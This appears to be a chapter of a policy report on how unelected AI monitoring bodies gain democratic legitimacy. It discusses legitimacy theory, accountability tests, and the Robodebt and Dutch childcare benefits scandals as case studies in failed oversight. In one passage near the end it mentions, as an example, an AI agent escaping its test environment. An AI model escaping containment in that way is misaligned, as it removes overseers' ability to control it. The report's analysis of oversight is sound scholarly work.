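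## How unelected monitoring bodies can add to democratic legitimacy

Voters cannot remove the head of the EU's AI Office or Britain's Information Commissioner, but legislators gave both bodies their powers partly for voters' sake, because most people cannot check how companies and governments use AI. The political scientist Majone (1998) argued that letting independent regulators make important policy choices raises new problems of democratic legitimacy. A power has democratic legitimacy if the people subject to it have good reason to accept that it is theirs to authorise and control.

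One source of legitimacy is that elected politicians can take back an agency's power. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, points out that independent agencies generally owe their independence to legislation, which also sets their purposes and the means they can use. If an agency stays in conflict with what political majorities care about, legislators can reverse its choices or end its independence. The European Central Bank is an exception because its mandate is in the EU treaties, which member states can change only unanimously. The AI Office is easier to control because it enforces an ordinary law, which the EU amended within eight months. But the power to repeal a law gives little immediate help to a person whom the regulator fails.

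### Citizens' say, procedure and results

According to Scharpf, people who believe that a government is legitimate feel obliged to follow its rules, even when the rules go against their interests and they could easily avoid punishment. In modern democracies, he argues, this belief has two main sources. Governments gain input legitimacy when citizens have a say and governments respond to what they want, and output legitimacy when policies solve problems that people share.

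Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on what happens between citizens' demands and the final policy. Schmidt describes this as government "with" the people, in addition to Abraham Lincoln's government by and for the people. Officials gain throughput legitimacy by working efficiently, answering for their decisions, publishing information and consulting organised groups.

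The table applies the three sources to the AI Office.

| Source of legitimacy | What an AI regulator would need | Evidence on the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say | Elected legislators set its aims and can change them | The European Parliament and member states passed the AI Act and amended it in 2026 |
| Fair and open procedure | It explains its decisions and listens to more than the largest companies | Over 1,000 participants contributed to the code of practice, but the Commission would not say when OpenAI reported the German wiki incident |
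| Good results | AI does less harm than it would without the regulator | Four months after its powers began, it had announced no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic |

Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, observe that scholars often let good results offset a lack of participation, or the reverse, but that fair procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure, however, can discredit both. If a company secretly wrote the safety test that its model later passed, people would have reason to doubt the result even if the model was safe.

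The parts of good procedure can also conflict. The AI Office promises confidentiality to employees who report their company, so it cannot publish everything it knows. Consulting widely can make the process less fair if most participants work for businesses.

Scharpf includes two aims under output legitimacy: preventing officials from abusing their power and enabling them to solve problems. Each extra body that can block a decision helps prevent abuse but makes it harder to solve problems. If an AI company could appeal three times before a recall, it would be well protected against a biased regulator, but people would remain exposed to a dangerous model for longer.

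The legitimacy a regulator needs depends on what it decides. Scharpf argues that policies need stronger justification when they affect people's life, liberty or property, or their deeply held values. A regulator could probably settle the format of a label for AI-generated pictures without much public debate, but it would need a much stronger mandate to decide how many honest benefit claimants a fraud-detection model may delay.

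### Why elections are not enough

The philosopher Mathias Risse writes in his chapter of *Current and Future Approaches to AI Governance* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022) that citizens of modern democracies take part in large numbers but only occasionally. Between elections, the state can seem distant and the executive can become too strong. Ancient Athens dealt with this partly through rotation, drawing 500 men by lot each year to run daily affairs and prepare the business of the citizens' assembly, so that nobody was well placed to take over.

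In *The decentering of democracies*, the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon writes that many people lost faith in elections between 1890 and 1920. They came to feel, he says, that elections and parliaments produced governments that served special interests. They still wanted majorities to choose governments but no longer assumed that a majority would govern well.

Rosanvallon argues that citizens can constrain a government by means other than elections. They can watch it, stop it from doing something, or put its conduct on trial. *The people as judge* (Rosanvallon and Goldhammer, 2010) calls the last of these a radical extension of oversight. He describes all three practices as organised distrust. *Unpolitical democracy* (Rosanvallon and Goldhammer, 2010) argues that they have changed democracies so much that nobody can understand one from its constitution alone. His later work calls for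 a "permanent democracy" in which people oversee the executive continuously, according to Inside Story's *Good Government*.

Rosanvallon also bases the legitimacy of independent authorities on their impartiality. An elected government has the support of a majority, so it usually has opponents. A regulator can earn a different kind of legitimacy if it belongs to no party and treats like cases alike. It can lose that legitimacy by handling a single case badly, whereas a government that makes an unpopular decision still has its election victory.

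The political theorist John Keane called the wider system "monitory democracy" in *The Life and Death of Democracy* (2009). He argued that since 1945 many bodies outside parliament, from human rights groups to citizens' juries, have begun to scrutinise power. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) explains that a government that disclosed all its AI systems would produce more technical documents than any voter could read, so other organisations have to digest them. The Public Law Project did this when it obtained the DWP's internal analysis and drew attention to the disparities in it.

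The philosopher Philip Pettit focuses on what monitoring does for an individual. In his theory, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and leaves them alone. Elections don't remove this danger, because a majority can ignore a minority, so people also need the power to contest a decision before someone impartial.

The Universal Credit advances model illustrates Pettit's point. It flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, and many foreign nationals cannot vote in British general elections. Even those who can vote are too few to make a day's delay in benefit payments an election issue. An equality regulator that took up their complaint would give them some of the control over the policy that they lack as voters.

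These are good arguments for having monitoring bodies, but they do not prove that any particular body deserves its power. Contesting a decision takes time, money and knowledge, so well-organised people will do it more often. If distrust goes so far that citizens treat every official as corrupt, they may also reject representation altogether and turn to a leader who promises to do without it.

### Distrust as a design principle

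Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applies this tradition to the people who oversee AI. He draws on a paradox from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions do not rely on trust. Officials have limited terms, and courts can overrule them. A jury has twelve members partly because one juror might be corrupt.

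Laux divides overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers can influence a decision before the system produces its final result, like an official who decides a flagged benefit request. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. People in both positions may lack competence or have bad incentives, so Laux proposes six principles:

- Justification: an agency explains why it uses AI and shows that its overseers are competent, ideally with the kind of experiments that Green proposed.
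- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on repeat business from one developer.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which makes corruption harder and may cancel out individual biases.
- Limited competence of institutions: no overseer holds all the power, and bodies with similar technical skill check one another.
- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a system harms can complain, appeal or sue.
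- Transparency: the public can learn whether a human is really involved, how well overseers perform in tests, and whether they themselves use AI to do the job.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on after two years may leave just as they have learned how a developer's models work. Taking powers away from a skilled regulator protects against abuse, but those powers may go to a less skilled one. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes, especially if the first person to speak sways the rest.

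Laux therefore expects his principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. He did not test this, and the effects would differ from one workplace to another. He wrote about drafts of the AI Act, so not all of his criticisms apply to the final law.

The rule that two people must confirm a face recognition match, which Laux also discusses, did survive. He thinks it makes sense as a guard against bad incentives, since two people are harder to corrupt than one. He argues that if lawmakers wanted greater accuracy, they should have added a third person, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements.

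The final Act does not meet Laux's first principle, because it does not expressly require deployers to test their reviewers. It does put some of the other principles into practice by giving people a way to complain and letting authorities inspect documents.

### Who must explain, to whom, and with what consequences

Organisations use the word "accountability" freely because it suggests trustworthiness. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, in a way that people can test. Those in power are accountable if they must answer to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator, that can question and judge them, and if they may face consequences.

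Historically, subjects answered to their ruler, whereas today people expect those in power to answer to them. In 1085, William I of England made landholders give an account of what they possessed, which his agents recorded in the Domesday Books.

Several arrangements in AI governance look like accountability, but not all of them pass the test.

| Arrangement | Who explains, and to whom | Possible consequences | Is it accountability? |
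|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's formal questions to OpenAI | The company, to the Commission | Fines and orders | Yes |
| The parliamentary hearing on benefit fraud | The DWP's leaders, to MPs | Public criticism and pressure on ministers | Yes, mostly with informal consequences |
| Britain's public register of algorithms | Departments, to anyone who looks | None from the register itself | No, it is transparency |
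| The Commission's call for comments on a template for rights assessments | Nobody has to justify past conduct | None | No, it is consultation |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Companies, to the institute, if they agree | None by law | Not in the full sense, because companies can refuse |

Transparency and consultation are still useful, although neither makes anyone answer for what has already happened. An MP may find a system in the register and ask a minister about it, and early comments can prevent a mistake that a later hearing could not undo.

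Bovens does not require the forum to punish anyone itself. Many ombudsmen and audit offices can only publish their findings and leave parliament to put pressure on a minister. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence. This makes the test fairer to bodies with few legal powers, but also less clear, since almost any criticism might embarrass someone. For AI companies, it seems sensible to ask whether the likely embarrassment would be enough to change what they do.

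It can also be hard to decide who should answer for a failure. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands", because many officials handle a policy before it takes effect, and some who shaped it have left by the time it fails. With AI, one company may train a model, another may build it into a product, and an agency may choose the threshold at which it flags a claimant. A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, its head, all its members, or each person for their own part.

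Bovens considers the last approach the fairest, but it requires a careful inquiry into who did what. Without one, blame can fall on the person nearest the failure, as it did on the safety driver in the Uber crash. Fining the organisation avoids this but may leave the manager who made the worst decision unpunished. A forum could combine the two approaches by penalising the company first and then finding out which people had the power to prevent the harm.

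### Weak and strong democratic control

Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that accountability comes too late for people a system has already harmed, and that it can miss harm that no single decision caused. If an agency automates its casework for years and then withdraws a faulty system, it may no longer have staff who can do the work. He therefore wants citizens to control AI itself, and distinguishes a weak form of control from a strong one.

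Weak democratic control covers only the government's use of AI and has three conditions. Citizens must at least know that each system exists, what it is for and what it can do. The government must use the system under laws that voters can influence through elections. An authority independent of the executive must supervise it. For important systems, Bogiatzis-Gibbons would require legislation that expressly permits them, because adopting a tool that ranks families by risk is a policy decision, unlike buying word-processing software.

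Even this weak form is demanding. The DWP discloses what the advances model is for but keeps its design secret, and it assessed the model's fairness itself. Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that even the well-known registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki often lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons draws the idea of the independent authority from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a separate branch of government to control officials. Sun feared that a legislature would abuse its power to impeach when a rival party held the presidency and neglect it when its own party did. Taiwan partly adopted his plan in its Control Yuan. A similar body for AI could restrict or stop a government system as well as criticise it. Since few countries will rewrite their constitutions for this, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can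 remove only for good cause.

Strong democratic control extends to private AI and gives people affected by AI a say. A national citizens' assembly would set the broad purposes for which society permits AI, and a successor would meet periodically to reconsider them. Other bodies would make binding rules for particular sectors. One for the care of older people might include older people, care workers, care home managers and relatives who provide care.

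These assemblies would not pick training data or accuracy measures. If a warehouse tracks its workers, for example, society might set general limits on tracking, and workers' representatives would supervise how the employer applied them. This would give regulators a public decision about values to enforce, which they often lack.

Strong control is harder to organise. Someone has to decide who counts as affected, and young children and people with dementia may need others to speak for them. Assemblies also cost money and could compete with parliaments, which is partly why Bogiatzis-Gibbons does not want the national assembly to sit continuously.

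AI may also influence the people who are supposed to control it. According to the Knight Institute essay, AI systems can shape citizens' preferences, for example through the news an algorithm shows them. An assembly might then endorse a technology partly because that technology had shaped its members' preferences. This is a reason to let members hear evidence away from their usual feeds and question experts who disagree, but not a reason to prefer elections, which face the same problem.

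### Experts, industry and false reassurance

Critics object that independent regulators let experts rule. Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for political choices that specialists make among themselves, such as a standards committee's decision about what makes a hiring tool fair.

Majone's defence, as Scharpf summarises it, is that regulators who pursue economic efficiency can improve general welfare without harming anyone's significant interests. On this view, they need no further approval from voters, and politicians should not intervene. Scharpf replies that nearly all regulation creates losers. When the EU opened monopoly services such as telecommunications and railways to competition, many consumers benefited, but hundreds of thousands of jobs disappeared.

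Scharpf's reply is even stronger for AI. Raising the score at which a welfare office investigates a claim spares some honest people and lets some fraud through, and no technical method can determine which matters more. A better defence of experts is that elected politicians or citizens' assemblies can choose the values and leave the methods to specialists. The boundary between values and methods is not always clear, because experts influence a choice when they decide which options to present. This influence would be easier to see if opposing experts questioned each other in public.

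Industry may also capture the regulator. One way this happens, according to Wong in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, is that companies write their own rules while legislators are still working on a law, and governments that lack expertise later turn those rules into law. Rules that companies wrote to suit themselves can then bind everyone, though no citizen had a say. Companies may also move to the country with the mildest rules, which tempts other governments to relax theirs.

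Wong accepts that self-regulation can be quick and well informed, so any remedy should still draw on what companies know. Laux's principles offer some protection, since auditors who must rotate have less reason to please a client, and a rival body can expose a lenient auditor. But these measures need many qualified people, and few are available for the most advanced models.

The worst outcome might be a monitoring body that reassures the public without controlling anything. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board's bylaws use the word "people" where a company would normally say "customers", and others have compared it to a supreme court. But Meta funds the board, and the public has almost no part in it. Companies could use the existence of such a body to argue that public regulation is unnecessary.

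The board has some power. Laux notes that in 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed, which gave the person who posted it a real appeal. But the board decides individual cases and doesn't control the system that keeps producing them. Meta, which created the board, also decides what kinds of cases it can hear.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons doubts that voluntary bodies of this kind will become stronger on their own. Informal rules have become binding mostly in local settings, where participants were roughly equal, had similar interests, made credible promises and could watch each other. The AI industry, by contrast, is international and secretive, and a few companies dominate it. An AI monitoring body is more likely to have real control if the company it watches cannot cut the body's budget, narrow its remit or ignore its decisions.

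### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

People can accept an oversight arrangement that does not deserve their acceptance. In an online experiment that Laux cites, Aoki (2021) found that people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told that a human was in the loop. So people can trust a system because it has a human reviewer before they know whether the reviewer is any good. Laux does not report the number of participants or the size of the effect, and the finding concerns a human reviewer, not an independent regulator.

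Laux also cites research by Metcalf and colleagues (2019) in which people found automated assistants more trustworthy if they seemed human. A company therefore has a reason to make its system look as if a person were involved, even when there is no human reviewer.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a reviewer can catch most of a system's mistakes and still add more errors than they remove. Such a reviewer's presence could increase people's trust in the system even as its decisions get worse. Similarly, in Yan's experiment with AI agents, people felt about equally in control whether they blocked much overreach or little.

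Continued use is not good evidence of legitimacy either. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites a review that found people often keep relying on technology platforms they do not trust. Someone who needs a benefit payment has little choice about the software that handles their claim.

*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains that a person can trust an institution in one respect and distrust it in another. A citizen might think that the UK AI Security Institute tests models expertly and still doubt that it could stop a dangerous release. That doubt would be well founded, because the institute has no power to do so. A survey that asked only "Do you trust the institute?" would miss this difference.

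A better experiment would tell some participants how well the overseer performs. Researchers could tell one group that an AI system decides benefit claims alone, a second that an official reviews its decisions, and a third how many errors that official corrects and creates. If the second and third groups accepted the decisions equally, even when the official made matters worse, people would be responding to the official's presence. A similar test for a regulator could tell some participants that it is independent and others how often it has inspected the system and what it then changed.

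The results would still not show whether the arrangement deserved acceptance. Judging that would require checking whether citizens could influence its aims, whether those in charge answered for their conduct, and whether it reduced harm. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, accuse the EU of a similar confusion because it treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. They warn that public trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

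Conversely, a regulator that published every incident it had missed might lose public confidence for a while, even though the disclosure would let legislators correct its work. If it were judged by surveys alone, it would score higher by not publishing them.

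## Who checks the monitoring bodies

A regulator judged by public confidence has a reason to hide its mistakes, so other bodies must be able to find them. In most democracies this work falls to parliamentary committees, courts, audit offices, ombudsmen, data protection authorities, campaign groups and the press. They monitor one another as well as the agencies that use AI.

### What each check can see and compel

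| Check | What it can see | What it can compel | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary committee | What departments and witnesses tell it | Documents and witnesses, in principle | It cannot make a government accept its advice |
| Court | The evidence in one dispute | Disclosure and a binding order | Someone has to sue |
| Audit office | An agency's accounts, records and often its IT systems | Access and answers | It can only report |
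| Ombudsman | Complaints, and the records it asks for | Documents and answers, in many countries | It can usually only recommend |
| Data protection authority | How an organisation uses personal data | Information, corrections and fines | Harm that involves no personal data |
| Campaign groups and the press | Leaks, people's own accounts and released documents | Only what freedom of information law allows | Agencies can withhold a great deal |

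Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights can require documents and examine witnesses, but Parliament has little power to punish people who refuse to cooperate. In 2019 the House of Commons found Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, in contempt for refusing to give evidence to a committee. It admonished him, and less than four months later he was a senior adviser to the prime minister.

Courts can give an agency binding orders, but these usually concern one person's case. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) makes the related complaint that a judgment against one AI system does not address systemic problems with the technology.

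Audit offices and ombudsmen both investigate the government and publish reports, but their powers to gather evidence can differ. According to *Introduction and key issues*, by Australia's Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, the Auditor-General could search an agency's IT systems directly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could enter an agency's offices and demand documents but had no legal right to search its systems, so the Ombudsman could not easily tell whether the agency had handed everything over.

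Campaigners and journalists have the weakest powers, but they don't need anyone's permission to start, and they can publish while an official inquiry is still waiting for a reply. In both cases below, public criticism came years before the government gave way.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it equally among the 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported:

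supposedly undeclared income = annual income / 26 − income reported for that fortnight

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the formula attributed A$1,000 of undeclared income to each of those 13 fortnights. Anyone who could not disprove this received a demand for repayment. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people needed payslips several years old.

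| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers | Advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law |
| March 2015 | Cabinet committee | Approved the scheme on a proposal that did not disclose the averaging |
| Late 2016 | Press and public critics | Said that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful |
| January 2017 | Department of Human Services | Paused the scheme to fix operational problems |
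| April 2017 | Ombudsman | Reported flaws but did not call averaging unlawful, and the scheme resumed |
| 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member | Ruled against debts based on averaging |
| May 2019 | Government | Wiped the debt in the first test case just before the hearing |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law |
| November 2019 | Federal Court | Ruled in a second test case that the scheme was unlawful |

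Because the scheme was already on hold, the Ombudsman had the best chance to stop it. But the Ombudsman's office only asked the two departments involved for information, although it could have issued formal notices backed by penalties. It apparently assumed that public servants would answer in good faith, but they withheld key documents. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017 and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman did receive that advice, it came with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal.

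An official in the other department told colleagues that the Ombudsman's draft was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). Agencies normally correct factual errors in a draft, but these officials also softened criticism.

The Ombudsman's office shares the blame. Its staff had drafted a passage about the scheme's legality, but the acting Ombudsman left it out. A weak report by an independent body can be worse than no report. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's defenders an answer to critics.

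Carney's tribunal rulings were correct in law, but they did not stop the department from averaging incomes. The department did not appeal against them, so no higher tier of the tribunal had to consider the question. It could also point to 114 other tribunal decisions that accepted averaging in the circumstances, although The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission found they had not considered the relevant law as Carney had. The University of Sydney (2023) accuses the government of gaming the courts too. The government wiped the debt in the first test case, which left the judge with nothing to decide. It wiped the debt in the second case as well, but refused to pay interest on money it had already taken, so that case continued.

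Lawsuits ended the Robodebt scheme after years of complaints had failed to. Groves's *The Ombudsman and Robodebt* (2025) credits a class action, whereas the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* credits the Federal Court's ruling of late 2019. Lawyers filed the class action in the same month as the ruling, and the government settled it a year later by agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

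Nobody examined the failed monitors thoroughly until after May 2022, when voters elected a new government that had promised a Royal Commission. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) discusses the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that did not or could not stop the scheme. Elections could not correct individual debt notices, but without the 2022 election the public might never have learned how officials had misled the Ombudsman.

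The National Anti-Corruption Commission took until 2026 to find that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. It cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer either official for prosecution, partly because key admissions made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. The rule prevents people from being convicted by answers they were compelled to give, but it means an inquiry may have to choose between learning what happened and getting anyone punished for it. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

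### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and demanded the money back if it suspected fraud. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which claims to check, and for a time the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in 2021 that an official then reviewed each high-scoring claim without being told why the model had selected it.

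The warnings came in this order:

- In 2014 the authority stopped payments to several hundred parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Some of them complained and went to court.
- In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised her managers that it had acted wrongly and should compensate these parents. They did not follow her advice, which became public only in 2020.
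- In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation.
- From 2018 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed more cases, while the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for documents.
- In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law.
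- In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.
- In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned the following month.

The Dutch and Australian monitors failed in almost opposite ways. The Dutch ombudsman was right in 2017 but could only make recommendations, and the authority did not compensate the families. The Australian Ombudsman could have obtained stronger evidence but missed the main point. A court stopped the Australian scheme, while the highest Dutch court in these cases had upheld the harsh rule for years. Relying on only one kind of monitor would therefore have been risky.

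In the Netherlands, no single body stopped the harm. Press reports and MPs' questions made the individual cases look like a pattern, and the Council of State then removed the legal basis for the harshest demands. The data protection authority had the strongest powers over the model but reported after the policy had begun to collapse. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, but this moved public money from one part of the state to another. The political consequences were also mixed, since the government resigned but voters made the prime minister's party the largest in parliament again two months later.

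### What carries over to present AI

Both systems were far simpler than current AI. A journalist with a calculator could show that Robodebt's formula was wrong, and an inspector could find nationality in the Dutch model's list of inputs. A modern model has no such formula to read, and it may infer nationality from an address or a way of writing. An ombudsman who obtained every relevant document might still miss such a fault, and would have to run the system on many test cases or compare outcomes for different groups to detect it.

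The monitors depended on the agency they were investigating, so the Australian government proposed two changes to the Ombudsman's powers in 2024. Officials would have to assist the Ombudsman, and investigators could search electronic records themselves, remotely if necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Bodies that monitor AI face the same dependence, and it may be worse for them because a company can be the only party that holds the logs. The same right of access would be useful for an AI system, but only if the investigators could also run the model.

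Investigations also take longer than some AI records last. More than two years passed between Carney's first rulings and the Federal Court's decision. In a similar case under the EU's AI Act, the six-month minimum period for keeping logs could end before anyone reached court, and the provider might have replaced the model several times. A monitor would need the power to order an agency to preserve the logs and the version of the model it used, as soon as credible complaints arrived.

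Requiring human involvement is not enough to prevent a repeat of Robodebt. In 2022 Australia passed a law to stop automated systems from cancelling jobseekers' payments without someone considering their circumstances. The Ombudsman found 964 cases in which payments were cancelled without this step, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'*. This suggests the office had become more willing to say when an agency had ignored the law. But monitors may also have less time for each case. Language models have greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, according to Boughey (2026) in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

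British officials made a smaller version of the mistake behind Australia's Robodebt, drawing a firm conclusion from incomplete records. HM Revenue and Customs tried to identify people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of cases they had not left permanently. Some had flown out and returned by land from the Republic of Ireland to Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight.

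### What British parliamentarians found

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, called social security less well regulated than healthcare. Her organisation's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. Ofcom told the same hearing that it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

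The regulators did not fully agree that there were gaps between their remits. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom could not immediately think of anything that fell outside all of them, but he said that some chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within Ofcom's online safety powers. None of the three regulators could refuse approval for a new AI product. The Information Commissioner's Office had to be consulted about some high-risk uses of personal data but had no veto, although it was about to gain powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses.

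The regulators were also cautious about a single AI regulator above them. Breeze wanted any co-ordinating body to delegate to Ofcom in its areas of expertise, and Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. They had an interest in saying so, since a new body could take over some of their work. But they also had a practical point, because an AI specialist may know little about housing or hospitals.

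The committee sided with the critics. In its report of 14 September 2026, it called for an AI bill and a statutory regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations and 39 conclusions. The main proposals were:

- duties that increase with risk and cover developers as well as the organisations that use their systems
- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
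- bans on uses such as subliminal techniques and guessing people's emotions, and on very powerful systems that could escape effective human control
- a duty to say when AI is being used in ways that significantly affect people, and what for.

Crick adds that the committee wanted developers to submit powerful models to the AI Security Institute, which would gain statutory powers.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also asks for clearer law on automated decisions in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), because a person can be present without being meaningfully involved. A stricter definition of "meaningful" would give more claimants the new right to demand human intervention, which applies only when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

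The committee wants the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed but not ratified. This may achieve less than it appears to. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office had told the committee that the convention would not materially change his organisation's powers, so most of the new protection would have to come from the rest of the bill.

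The government had two months to reply. Campaigners complained in a letter published on 1 December that it had missed the 14 November deadline (Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026)). Narayan (2026), the AI minister, had already written to a different committee in September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Business Quarter reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. The committee can call the minister back and embarrass him, but it cannot make him legislate.

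Pressure from Parliament has since grown. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee argued that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. An independent regulator could still enforce the limits that ministers and MPs set.

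### Independence and secrecy

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes the European AI industry, so it lacks the independence of a central bank. The European Parliament can question the Commission and dismiss all the commissioners together by a two-thirds majority, but it has no vote on who runs the Office. Two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, backed the November open letter that demanded stronger enforcement, but the letter was not a formal act of Parliament and the Commission had no duty to respond.

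The Act also created an Advisory Forum to bring in outside views. Uuk reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs for two-year terms at its second meeting, on 16 November. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents commercial ones. Having two chairs makes it harder for industry to control the agenda. But the Commission appoints the Forum's members, the Forum can only advise, and it gets its information about enforcement from the Office itself. It would be a stronger check if it could ask for documents and publish the Office's refusals.

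The American public knows less about how the government supervises AI than about some of the models. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing AI before release. Officials have good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as attack instructions that a model produced, but it is harder to see why the testing procedure should be secret. Without knowing the procedure, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether officials treat competing companies alike or whether a delay is related to safety.

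American law has traditionally limited the president's power to dismiss some regulators. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies, serve fixed terms. By statute, the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving any of these reasons. In September 2025, before hearing arguments in her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while the statute's validity was still undecided.

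In this case, the administration argued that voters elect the president to run the executive branch, so the president must be able to remove those who exercise its powers. Defenders of the statute reply that Congress is elected too, and that it chose to protect these officials so that a president could not make them favour allies or spare donors. The second argument is especially strong for AI, because the government is a major customer of the companies it supervises. But protection from dismissal does little for a regulator that cannot afford staff, and a government can weaken a monitor through its budget, as the frozen funding of the Equality and Human Rights Commission shows.

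### International monitors

AI incidents cross borders, so several governments want international bodies to watch for them. These bodies would be further from voters than national ones. A British citizen votes for an MP, whose party may form a government, which sends an official to an international board, which hires a secretariat. The citizen would find it hard to learn who had approved a bad decision, let alone remove them.

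Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the November open letter asked EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20, a group of large economies, set up after the 2008 financial crisis. That board consists of officials from finance ministries, central banks and regulators, reports to the G20 and cannot bind its members. If the new board followed this model, governments would choose its members and it would answer to governments, not to any parliament. It could still be useful, for instance by telling all members at once how an agent had escaped its test environment. A body that only shares information also needs less of a mandate than one that can stop a model's release.

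Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The negotiators would still have to make the hardest choices about independent checks, including who appoints the inspectors. If governments appointed them, a country with a powerful AI industry might block anyone too strict, and citizens of some G20 countries cannot vote their governments out. If companies appointed them, the inspectors could have the same conflicts of interest that credit rating agencies had.

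The compact's legal form also affects how much say Parliament has. In Britain, ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, and the Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. Ministers do not have to do this for a non-binding political declaration. A compact in that form would be quicker to agree and easier to revise, but MPs might never vote on it, even if British regulators later treated it as the standard.

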